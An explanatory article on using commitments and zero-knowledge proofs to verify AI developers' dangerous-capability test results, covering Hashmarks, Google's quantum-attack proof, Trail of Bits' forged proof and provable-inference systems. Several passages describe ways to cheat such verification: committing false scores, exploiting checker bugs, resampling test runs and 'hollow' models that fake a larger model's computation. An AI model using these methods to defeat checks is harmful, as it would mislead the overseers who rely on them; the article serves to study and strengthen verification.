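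On a rented server, each proof took about 33 minutes to generate, after four and a half minutes of preparation, and about 23 milliseconds to check. Much of the computation comes from running two hash functions and joining the results, which the system does because neither country trusts the other's standard function. To cheat, someone would have to find a collision in both functions at once. But joining the hashes protects only binding, because if one of the functions leaked its input, the joined hash would leak it too. Philippe and colleagues suggest more elaborate combinations that keep each property as long as one of the functions has it. An American and a Chinese developer might need something similar.

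At agreed intervals, each country can challenge the other to open selected fields. Russia might ask for the location and operation in one entry and learn that the warhead was undergoing maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. If the United States also opens the link to the previous entry, Russia can use the treaty's rules to infer that the warhead was already there, even if that entry stays sealed. Anyone planning to open a declaration in stages has to consider what the opened parts will reveal about the sealed ones.

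No state has publicly adopted either scheme, though the passport has come closest. In December 2022 its designers demonstrated it, using 50 invented passports, to 25 people from the White House, the State, Energy and Defense departments, the national laboratories and other organisations. *Demonstrating a Warhead Tracking System* (Brown, 2023) reports that the team's leader told the audience the system covered only declared warheads and was not a complete verification system. The team had contact with the Russian Academy of Sciences but had not discussed cryptography with it. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon et al., 2024) has since proposed combining the passport with sensors and inspections. Its foreword acknowledges that Russia's war against Ukraine has made nuclear limits a distant prospect.

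### A developer's sealed declaration

A and B could adapt the North Korean escrow to their test results. They would agree on a list of, say, 200 dangerous-capability tests and give each one a leaf, whether or not a developer had run it. If a developer hadn't run a test, its leaf would contain "not run", just as an empty grid point contains a commitment to nothing. If it had, the leaf's outer layer would contain the date and score, and the inner layer would contain the elicitation method. Each developer would include a random number from the other to prove that its declaration was fresh.

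The two developers could then open their declarations in stages, as each sees the other comply. A might open its cyberattack score once an evaluator had seen B's safeguard working, and its elicitation method after the safeguard had run for three months. If B dropped the safeguard, A would stop, and B would have only what A had already opened. One developer still has to go first at each stage, so the other can receive an item and give nothing in return. Small stages limit this loss, but the elicitation method may be worth more than the rest of A's report combined, so A would want to split it into smaller parts.

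Commitments can't enforce the threshold of 60. If A opens its commitment to a score of 72 and B then opens its commitment to a score of 50, A has already revealed its score.

Anthropic already uses commitments for a related purpose. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described software flaws found by Anthropic's model, most of them still unpatched. It included hashes of some of the flaw reports, so that the researchers could later prove they had the reports at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger contained 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, an entry shows only a hash and a date until the software's maintainers have received the report. The ledger then adds severity ratings, and once the disclosure period ends it names the project and the type of flaw. Anthropic also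 publishes the underlying document, which anyone can hash and compare with the original entry. The listed contents of that document don't include a random number to prevent guessing, but pages of technical detail are much harder to guess than a score.

The ledger also has two features that A and B should avoid. First, its commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so a rival should rely on the day it received the hash. Second, publishing a hash doesn't force a company to reveal the finding. In June, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, counted ten findings that were still sealed after Anthropic's 90-day deadline, although the company's policy allows exceptions.

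### An unchanged claim can still be false

A commitment shows that a claim has not changed since its author made it, but not that the claim was true. Carlini and colleagues note that the files behind their own hashes "could be empty". If B's model scored 41 and B commits to 64, the commitment will still open correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developers could start reporting their own test results within a year, but concludes that unverified reports provide "very little confidence" on their own.

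The commitment makes lying riskier. B has to choose its false score before it sees A's, and can't revise it if a former employee or a later test contradicts it. A developer can also commit to the model itself by hashing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the hashes at testing and deployment match, the developer has not swapped in another model. But the hash has to come from a source the developer can't fake, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using a secure enclave.

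*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes verification as checking that declarations are both correct and complete. Inspectors and satellites can check North Korea's sites, but satellites can't show what an AI model is able to do. The map also has a leaf for every possible site location, whereas a list of tests covers only the dangers its writers thought of. If A opens a leaf that reads "not run", B's only equivalent of a special inspection is to ask for the test to be run under supervision.

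### Publishing a test without its answers

A and B also need a test that both can use. If they shared a test on biological weapons along with its answers, they would in effect be distributing a manual for making such weapons. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions but only hashes of the answers.

Experts write questions, hash their answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they can and send back hashes of their own answers. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. Because it compares only hashes, it never needs to see an answer. After the questions and hashes are published, a developer puts the questions to its model, hashes each reply and counts how many match the published hashes.

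This only works for answers with one exact form, such as the standard name of a chemical, because a single different letter would prevent a match. The hashes also can't include a secret random number, because anyone taking the test must be able to check a reply. This makes it possible to guess the answers, so Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash function, which can take a minute per attempt on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, one core would need about a week to try 10,000 plausible answers, but a thousand cores would need only ten minutes. A model with some knowledge of the subject would make guessing faster by trying the most likely answers first. Developers also mark their own tests, so they can report any score they like.

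A more basic objection is that the questions themselves may be dangerous. A precise question about a pathogen reveals which pathogen and which step matter. Bricman acknowledges this, and cites evidence that al-Qaeda became interested in biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how easy they were to make. One remedy is to mix in harmless decoys. But if only a tenth of the questions are dangerous, a model that scores 90% could have failed all of the dangerous ones, and some questions would be unsafe to publish however many decoys were added. Bricman also suggests encrypting the questions in stages, so that the answers to one batch unlock the next, but the first batch would still be readable by anyone.

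For the most sensitive topics, the questions probably have to stay secret too. Testers would need to run the questions on a model without showing them to its developer. Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a double-blind test of this kind in *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments* (2026).

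## Proving that a dangerous finding exists without showing it

When A opens its commitment, B sees the score of 72. A zero-knowledge proof would let A convince B that the score is at least 60 without opening the commitment. The method also works for findings that aren't scores. For example, a developer could prove that it has a working attack on a piece of software without revealing the attack. In March 2026, Google used such a proof to announce a way to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer computing resources. Within about two months, one researcher had forged a better proof and another had worked out a design much like Google's.

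A zero-knowledge proof involves a prover, who knows a secret, and a checker, who wants to be sure that a statement about the secret is true. It has three properties:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the checker accepts the proof.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, no prover can get the checker to accept it, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: the checker learns only that the statement is true.

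### The square-root exchange

A small example from the 1980s shows how all three properties can hold at once. It uses a number *N*, the product of two large primes, and replaces each result with its remainder after division by *N*. If *N* is 77, 10² = 100 becomes 23. Squaring a number this way is easy, but finding a square root is as hard as finding the two primes, which no published method can do on an ordinary computer if *N* has 600 digits or more.

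The prover has a secret number, *s*, and has published its square, *v*. To show that she knows a square root of *v*, she and the checker repeat the following round:

1. The prover picks a new random number, *r*, and sends its square, *x* = *r*².
2. The checker tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover sends *r*, and the checker confirms that *r*² = *x*. On tails, she sends *r* × *s*, and the checker confirms that its square equals *x* × *v*.

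Suppose *N* = 77, *s* = 10 and *v* = 23, and the prover picks 5 and sends its square, 25. If the coin lands heads, she sends 5. If it lands tails, she sends 5 × 10 = 50, and the checker finds that 50² and 25 × 23 both leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 77.

A cheat who doesn't know *s* can prepare for heads by sending the square of a number she knows. She can prepare for tails by picking any number *y* and sending *y*² divided by *v*, because *y* will then pass the check. She can't prepare for both, since anyone who has both *r* and *r* × *s* can divide one by the other to get *s*. So she has a one in two chance of passing each round. Her chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million, and of passing 40, about one in a trillion.

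The checker learns nothing about *s* because he could have written the whole record of the exchange himself. He would choose heads or tails first, then use the cheat's trick to make up an *x* and an answer that fit. For the same reason, the record can't convince anyone else. That might suit A, because if B tossed its coins honestly, it would be convinced but have nothing to show a regulator or a journalist.

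### Proofs that anyone can check

A prover who wants to convince the public can't take coin tosses from everyone. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced the coin with a hash function. The prover prepares the *x* values for all the rounds, hashes them together, and uses the binary digits of the hash as the tosses. She can't fit the *x* values to the tosses, because changing any of them changes the hash and therefore the tosses. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time.

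However, a cheat can now make repeated attempts in private. With 20 rounds, she would need about a million attempts to find a hash that lets her pass, which would take a computer seconds. Designers therefore aim for something like 128 rounds, which would require about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

The square-root exchange proves only one kind of statement, but similar proofs exist for any statement whose evidence a computer can check in a reasonable time. Engineers used to translate each statement by hand into a network of additions and multiplications. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, does this for ordinary programs. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing*, describe four steps:

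1. The machine runs the program on the secret input and records every intermediate state in a table, with one row per instruction.
2. It encodes the processor's rules as equations that the table must satisfy. If an instruction adds two numbers, for example, an equation requires the result in that row to equal their sum.
3. The prover generates a short proof that the table satisfies all the equations.
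4. The checker verifies the proof in milliseconds, without running the program or seeing the table.

A could write a program that reads its score and the random number used in its commitment, then checks that they hash to the string B already holds and that the score is at least 60. B would learn that the committed score is at least 60, but not that it is 72. A would still have disclosed something first, without learning anything about B's score.

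### What Google announced

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's security depend on elliptic-curve cryptography. A user's private key is a number, *k*. The public key is a point on a curve, which the user's software computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could compute *k* from the public key. Nobody has built one, so defenders want to know how large it would have to be.

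*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that breaking elliptic curve cryptography would take far fewer quantum computing resources than earlier research had found. It counts logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The estimate is based on two circuits, one designed to save qubits and the other to save gates. The best earlier circuits needed either more than twice as many logical qubits and about 200 million Toffoli gates, or about 1,100 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates.

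| | Qubit-saving circuit | Gate-saving circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed for the whole attack** | 1,200 qubits, 90 million Toffoli gates | 1,450 qubits, 70 million Toffoli gates |
| **Proved for one point addition** | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates |

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a scaled-up version of Google's existing hardware could run either circuit with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. If the machine did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might have time to redirect a payment. For comparison, the record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

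The same team had published its circuits for attacking RSA, another widely used form of cryptography. This time it withheld the circuits because it feared that attackers would use them as blueprints. It published estimates of the computing resources an attack would need because people who overestimate them may put off replacing vulnerable cryptography. The few months that software makers normally get to repair a flaw would be too short to move a whole currency to new cryptography. Publishing the estimates without evidence was not a good option either, since an alarming claim that nobody can check could damage a currency whose value depends on public confidence. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reports that Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, had found the improvement a year earlier and wanted to publish it, but met with objections, and that the proof was a compromise.

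### What Google proved

Google's proof covers only one part of the attack, adding two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses, which accounts for most of the computation. The whole attack needs 28 of these additions. In the qubit-saving circuit, each takes 2.9 million gates, including about 200,000 for table lookups, so the total is about 81 million, within the 90 million claimed. The proof doesn't cover the estimates of how many physical qubits and minutes the attack needs, which rest on ordinary engineering arguments.

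An ordinary computer can simulate the point addition, because this part of the attack uses only a restricted set of quantum operations. Google wrote a program that takes the secret circuit as its input and does four things:

1. It computes the circuit's hash and publishes it as a commitment.
2. It uses the circuit itself as the seed for generating 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and checks the answers.
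4. It confirms that the circuit stays within the published limits on qubits and Toffoli gates, and uses no more than 17 million operations in total.

Google ran the program in a zkVM called SP1 and published the resulting proof. SP1's usual proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so the team wrapped the result in a Groth16 proof, which is. Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge such a proof.

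The tests show only that the circuit is very likely right on at least 99% of inputs, but that is enough, because Shor's algorithm would then fail at most 1% of the time. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. A thousand tests would be plenty if an outsider chose them. But Google could have kept adjusting a bad circuit until it drew a set of tests that it happened to pass, and using 9,024 tests makes that infeasible.

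The statement itself revealed a few facts about the method, including that Google did the additions with a standard reversible circuit and used lookup tables to combine several additions into one. Babbush and colleagues judged that neither fact would surprise an attacker, because recent work on the problem had used the same techniques.

### A forged proof

In April 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a circuit that seemed to beat both of Google's. The circuit supposedly used 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how Keegan Ryan, a researcher at the company, produced the proof.

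Google's program didn't check that every instruction in the secret circuit was one of the 18 valid types. Ryan found an invalid code that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it. His circuit performed almost six million of these gates, but the program reported zero. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output. This let Ryan erase qubits, which the rules of quantum circuits forbid, so he could build his circuit largely from ordinary logic.

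Google's original checking code accepted the proof, and nobody could have distinguished it from a genuine breakthrough by examining the cryptography. The zkVM correctly proved that Google's program had run and accepted a circuit, but bugs in the program had let it accept a bad one. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs shift trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and proof systems. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published its program, so A and B should share their checking programs with each other.

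The zkVM can have bugs too, and a missing equation may let a false calculation through. In OpenVM, for example, a missing limit on the size of a single byte let a prover replace 4,095 with 8,191 in the middle of a calculation. Wen and colleagues built a tool that looks for such gaps and found 14 new bugs in six leading zkVMs, all since patched. Some of these bugs made the machine fail on valid programs, while others let a prover cheat. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor found a critical flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries that let a prover forge certain results. This is a problem for A and B, because if their models are as good at hacking as their scores suggest, each developer could use its model to find ways to cheat the other's proof system.

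### The secret comes out

On 1 June 2026 the French researcher André Schrottenloher published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, along with the full design and code. The circuits are close to Google's in size, using about 1.5% more qubits and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Bischoff writes that Google's algorithm stayed secret for only a few days, but Gidney, who knows the algorithm, congratulated Schrottenloher on being the first to match it, two months after Google's publication.

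Gidney thinks the team had revealed the secret before it published the proof. The most resource-intensive part of a point addition is a multiplication. The team had described a way to multiply with fewer qubits four months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Schrottenloher read the earlier papers and combined their ideas.

Others soon went further. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender et al., 2026) describes a public contest to find the most efficient circuit for point addition. More than 100 people took part, with help from AI agents. Each circuit's score was its number of qubits times its average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the contestants had cut the score from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion, half what Google's gate-saving circuit would score. The contest's task was slightly easier than Google's, but the organisers also built a version suited to the full attack.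 It needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than either of Google's circuits, although the two groups count some resources differently. Google's proof had given the contestants a precise target, and an automatic checker made it easy for their AI agents to work towards it.

### Is a secret proof better than publication?

Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other research teams to follow Google's example and publish proofs of this kind, so that people could verify a threat without getting instructions for an attack. They consulted the US government before publishing.

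Gidney has since come to the opposite view: "We should just publish openly." One of his objections is that secrecy attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks a well-publicised secret could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He says Google's paper led directly to the contest, which supports this objection. He also argues that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. The mathematician George Dantzig, for example, solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence for this, because he also had the team's earlier papers to guide him. Gidney's remaining objection is that people could be coerced into revealing the method. A proof hides the method but reveals who knows it, so a criminal or a hostile state learns whom to threaten.

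The value of a two-month delay depends on the finding. No quantum computer could have run Google's circuits in those two months, so the delay protected nobody. For a flaw in hospital software, two months might be long enough to write and install a patch. Trail of Bits points out that even then, defenders benefit from eventually learning the technical details, which a proof doesn't reveal.

If A sends its proof only to B, it won't prompt many others to pursue the capability, but B still learns that the capability is achievable and that A's computers hold the method.

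### Proving that software has a flaw

Before Google's announcement, researchers had proved in zero knowledge that ordinary software was vulnerable. Their work addressed distrust between people who find flaws and companies that pay rewards for them. The company may fear that the finder is exaggerating, and the finder may fear that the company will cut the reward once it has seen the attack. *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023) reports that finders often send a video of the attack, such as one showing the calculator opening on a machine where that should be impossible, but such videos are easy to fake.

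DARPA, the US military research agency, funded a programme called SIEVE to find a better method. As its manager, Josh Baron, explained to SC Media, an engineer describes the software as a logical circuit that outputs 1 if the input is a useful attack and 0 otherwise. The finder then proves that she has an input that produces a 1. DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) gives the example of a smart lock. A team led by Trail of Bits locked it, threw away the key, opened it through a flaw in its processor, and proved, without revealing how, that this was possible.

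Another team, led by the company Galois, built a tool called Cheesecloth and tested it on known flaws in three programs (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, *Cheesecloth*, 2023): GRIT, which converts images for an old games console; FFmpeg, which plays and converts video; and OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. In the first two, a malformed image makes the program write outside the memory set aside for it. The OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, was in how a server echoed messages. The sender stated the message's length, and the server didn't check it. A sender who overstated the length also got back whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include other users' passwords.

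Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs* gives later times for the same three tasks.

| Program | Steps in the attack | Data exchanged (2023 paper) | Time (2023 paper) | Time (March 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GRIT** | 5,000 | 845 MB | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s |
| **FFmpeg** | 79,000 | 19 GB | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s |
| **OpenSSL** | 1.3 million | 460 GB | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min |

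The Heartbleed proof shows that a password from one user's connection leaked to another's. It reveals an upper bound on the number of steps and some information about the types of instruction involved, but doesn't directly reveal that the flaw involves echoed messages. However, the checker has to know which program is vulnerable, and in 2026 that may be enough for a rival with a capable model to start searching for the flaw. One remedy is to prove that at least one program on a list has a flaw. Cuéllar and colleagues mention an earlier method that could do this for short pieces of code.

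Green and colleagues' method can't handle Spectre, which exploits a processor's internal shortcuts, or Row Hammer, which depends on the physical behaviour of memory chips, because their processor model leaves out both the shortcuts and the physical behaviour. They also warn that a finder who chooses the wrong statement to prove may produce a valid but meaningless proof, and Ryan's forgery was a later example of this.

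The three flaws proved with Cheesecloth were all already public. According to Babbush and colleagues, earlier work generally seems to have used known flaws to show that the technique was feasible, whereas Google used it to disclose a new attack.

### Which AI findings a program can check

An AI developer could use these methods if its model had found an attack that a program can test. *Antiproof* (2026) defines a "proof of exploitability" as an end-to-end test that demonstrates what an attacker can do to a deployed system, such as run code or get past a login. The developer could run such a test inside a zkVM if the system were simple enough to simulate there. The methods also suit attacks on blockchains. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains that a prover can publish the state of the accounts before and after the attack and hide the transactions in between.

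Broken cryptography can be even easier to demonstrate. In a joint statement that OpenAI published on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. If such a weakness allowed a practical attack, a sceptic could create a new pair of keys, hand over the public one and ask for the private one. By returning the correct private key, the company would prove that it could carry out the attack without revealing how. If the weakness only reduced the theoretical amount of computation an attack needs, the company would need something closer to Google's proof.

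Even a flawless proof of this kind shows only that A has an attack, not that A's model found it. A's staff could have written or bought the attack. To prove that the model found it, or that the model scored 72 on a whole test, A would have to prove what the neural network computed, which takes far more computation.

Other findings depend on events that no program can observe. To learn whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer might give it to 50 novices, give another 50 only a search engine, and have experts grade each group on a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. A could prove that the grades in its files differ greatly between the groups, but not that the novices were really novices, that the second group had no other help, or that the experts graded honestly. Similarly, a program can examine the sequence that a biological design tool produces,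 but only a laboratory test can confirm that the sequence works. For findings like these, B would need evidence from someone who witnessed the tests.

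## Proving test results about an AI model, and what it costs

A language model is a program, so in principle A can prove in zero knowledge that its model scored at least 60 on the cyberattack test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proved scores for several kinds of neural network, all small by today's standards. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without exchanging messages with the prover. For a test with written answers, the proof has four steps:

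1. A commits to its model's weights. The commitment is the model's fingerprint.
2. A translates each layer of the network into equations in whole numbers.
3. A runs the model on the test questions and proves that the numbers at every stage satisfy those equations, with the committed weights.
4. A adds equations for the grading. They compare each answer with the answer key, add up the marks and require a total of at least 60.

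B checks the proof against the fingerprint, the test and the threshold without seeing the weights or the model's answers. South and colleagues used public questions, but the test's author could instead commit to the questions and the answer key, and A could prove its score against those commitments.

A zkVM is too slow for proving a large model's test results, because a model that uses 17 billion weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) performs about 34 billion arithmetic operations per token. Designers instead build proof systems around the few operations that neural networks repeat.

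### Why matrix multiplication is cheap to prove

Most of those operations are part of matrix multiplications, in which the model multiplies a grid of numbers representing the text, *X*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to get a third grid, *Y*. Checking a product takes much less work than computing it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a method that reduces all of *Y* to one number with the help of a random number, *z*.

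Suppose *X* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *W* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *z* is 10, the entries of *Y* combine into

19 + 10 × 22 + 100 × 43 + 1,000 × 50 = 54,539.

Combining each column of *X* and each row of *W* first gives the same number without computing *Y*:

(1 + 100 × 3) × (5 + 10 × 6) + (2 + 100 × 4) × (7 + 10 × 8) = 54,539.

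For larger matrices, where *W* has *b* columns and the counting starts from 0, the rule is

Σᵢⱼ *z*^(*ib* + *j*) *Y*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (Σᵢ *z*^(*ib*) *X*ᵢₖ) × (Σⱼ *z*^*j* *W*ₖⱼ).

A has to commit to *Y* before it learns *z*. If it knew that *z* was 10, it could change 50 to 51 and 43 to 33, and the total would stay the same. For any wrong answer in this example, at most three values of *z* would hide the error, and real systems draw *z* from so many values that the chance of drawing one that hides an error is negligible. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the product this way takes about 50 million.

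Most provers for large models use a related method called sumcheck. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that sumcheck reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, each with a fresh random challenge, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. The prover's work grows with the number of entries in the matrices, not with the much larger number of multiplications.

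### Why the other layers are harder

Between these multiplications, a model computes exponentials, square roots and divisions, which can't be written as short equations in whole numbers. Provers usually handle them with a lookup table that lists every valid pair of input and output in advance. They then prove that each pair the model used is in the table. The proof takes more computation as the number of lookups and the size of the table grow.

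For a square root, the prover can supply the answer and then prove that it is correct. For example, to prove that the square root of 150, rounded down, is 12, it shows that 12² is at most 150 and 13² is more than 150. But these proof systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, where "more" and "less" have no direct meaning, so comparisons need extra checks.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for models such as Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. For a single text of 16,384 tokens, the prover has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and perform about 700 billion lookups.

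Rounding causes a different problem. AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in another order can change the result. This can change a token and all the text after it. Most provers avoid this by using a whole-number version of the model, which behaves slightly differently. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

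Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the whole-number version is not the model customers use. Song's alternative leaves the running model unchanged, records its calculations and proves a random sample of them, allowing for ordinary rounding errors. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

Song's objection matters less for a dangerous-capability finding, because if the whole-number version of A's model can break into networks, A has a model that can break into networks. The difference between the two versions matters more for B, whose score of 64 is only four points above the threshold. B would have to test the whole-number version, which might score 59.

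### From GPT-2 to a 400-billion-parameter model

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported proving one step of GPT-2 in under 25 seconds. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its smallest version has 124 million weights. A language model writes one token at a time, so a long answer would need a separate proof for each token.

Two later systems avoid this by waiting until the answer is complete. The model can then process the whole text in one pass and show which token it would have chosen next at every position. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reduced proving time to 0.40 seconds per token on GPT-2 for a 512-token text, and Xia and colleagues report 0.30 seconds for a newer version. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved 174 tokens a minute on GPT-2 and 86 on the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. It reached up to 1,855 tokens a minute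 with the work spread over several machines.

In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding and much higher speeds on a much larger model, Gemma 4 31B. On one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, it reported 53 tokens a second for one text of 16,000 tokens and 77 for four texts of 4,000. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which quotes the company's posts, Attestable called these alpha results. The company's technical post doesn't include the name of the proof system, a soundness analysis, the total proving time or the memory required. As of 12 August, Attestable had released nothing that would let an outsider repeat the measurements. A rival deciding whether to accept such a proof would need the soundness analysis most, because a proof system can be very fast if it lets the prover cheat.

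Anthropic published far more detail about its own prover, FlashProve, in November. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way to prove that a reply came from a particular model, and suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives a speed of 111 tokens a second on one H100 when the prover handles 24 requests together, and 17 tokens a second when it handles one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

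*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the other computing requirements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and is done once per model. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The release also includes a slower checker written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The team proved that this checker accepts only statements covered by its soundness theorem, which should make a forgery like Keegan Ryan's harder. But someone still has to read the theorem and confirm that it describes the right thing.

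FlashProve's headline speed should be interpreted carefully, however. Solberg points out that by default a proof covers a window of up to 1,024 tokens but checks only the model's choice of the next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use. Without that check, A could try each test question many times and submit the best run. In Solberg's system, Sable, the random choices depend on a number that the client supplies, so B could supply it after A has committed to its model. Sable also checks every token and the point at which the reply ends. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a private model's weights.

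### The cost of a million-token test

A test with 100 tasks, each taking the model 10,000 tokens, uses a million tokens. The last column below shows how long a million tokens would take at each reported speed. The systems differ in hardware, security and length of text, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Hardware | Reported speed | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
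| **zkGPT, 2025** | GPT-2 | One CPU server | 25 seconds per token | 289 days |
| **zkAgent, 2026** | GPT-2 | One CPU server | 0.40 seconds per token | 4.6 days |
| **DeepProve, May 2026** | GPT-2 | One CPU server | 174 tokens a minute | 4 days |
| **DeepProve, May 2026** | Gemma 3 270M | One CPU server | 86 tokens a minute | 8.1 days |
| **DeepProve, distributed** | Not specified | Several machines | 1,855 tokens a minute | 9 hours |
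| **Attestable, August 2026** | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 to 77 tokens a second | 3.6 to 5.2 hours |
| **FlashProve, November 2026** | Llama 4 Maverick | One H100 | 111 tokens a second | 2.5 hours |
| **Sable, November 2026** | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 tokens a second | 6.3 hours |

Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so a million tokens would cost about $16. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally, so if A spends $1,000 on chips to run its test, the proof will cost $72,000 to $94,000. A large developer could easily afford this for an occasional exchange of findings, but not for every reply to its customers.

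Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, but some open models give an idea of the scale. Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model, has about a trillion weights and uses about 32 billion for each token. If proving time grows in line with the weights in use, FlashProve would need a little under five hours for a million tokens with Kimi K2. It would need about two and a half days for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Judging by its speed on GPT-2, DeepProve's single server would need nearly three years for a model that uses as many weights per token as Kimi K2. The developer could shorten these times by dividing the work among many chips.

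Long tasks are a bigger obstacle than large models. An agent that spends hours attacking a network may read and write millions of tokens, and it has to keep much of that text in its context. FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request and Attestable at most 16,000. Longer texts also take more time per token to prove, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Sable took 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens each, but 398 seconds to prove one text of the same total length.

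The cyberattack test also involves a target machine that replies to the model's commands, and A could fake those replies to make an attack look successful. zkAgent can attach a separate proof to each reply from a tool. If the tool is a program, a zkVM proves that it ran correctly. If it's a website, the proof shows that the reply came over an encrypted connection to that site. On one real coding task, the whole proof took about 100 seconds. Proving the behaviour of an entire simulated company network would take far more work, so an independent evaluator would probably have to run the target and sign its replies.

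Grading takes little computation to prove if success means finding a secret string that the test's author has hidden on the target, since A only has to prove a comparison of two strings. If a second AI model grades written answers, A has to prove that model's calculations too. Developers willing to trust the chip's manufacturer could run the test and the grading together in a secure enclave at a small fraction of the cost.

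### Hollow models

A proof of this kind shows that weights with the published fingerprint produced the answers, but not what sort of model those weights belong to. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can advertise a large model, do only a small model's computation, and still produce valid proofs.

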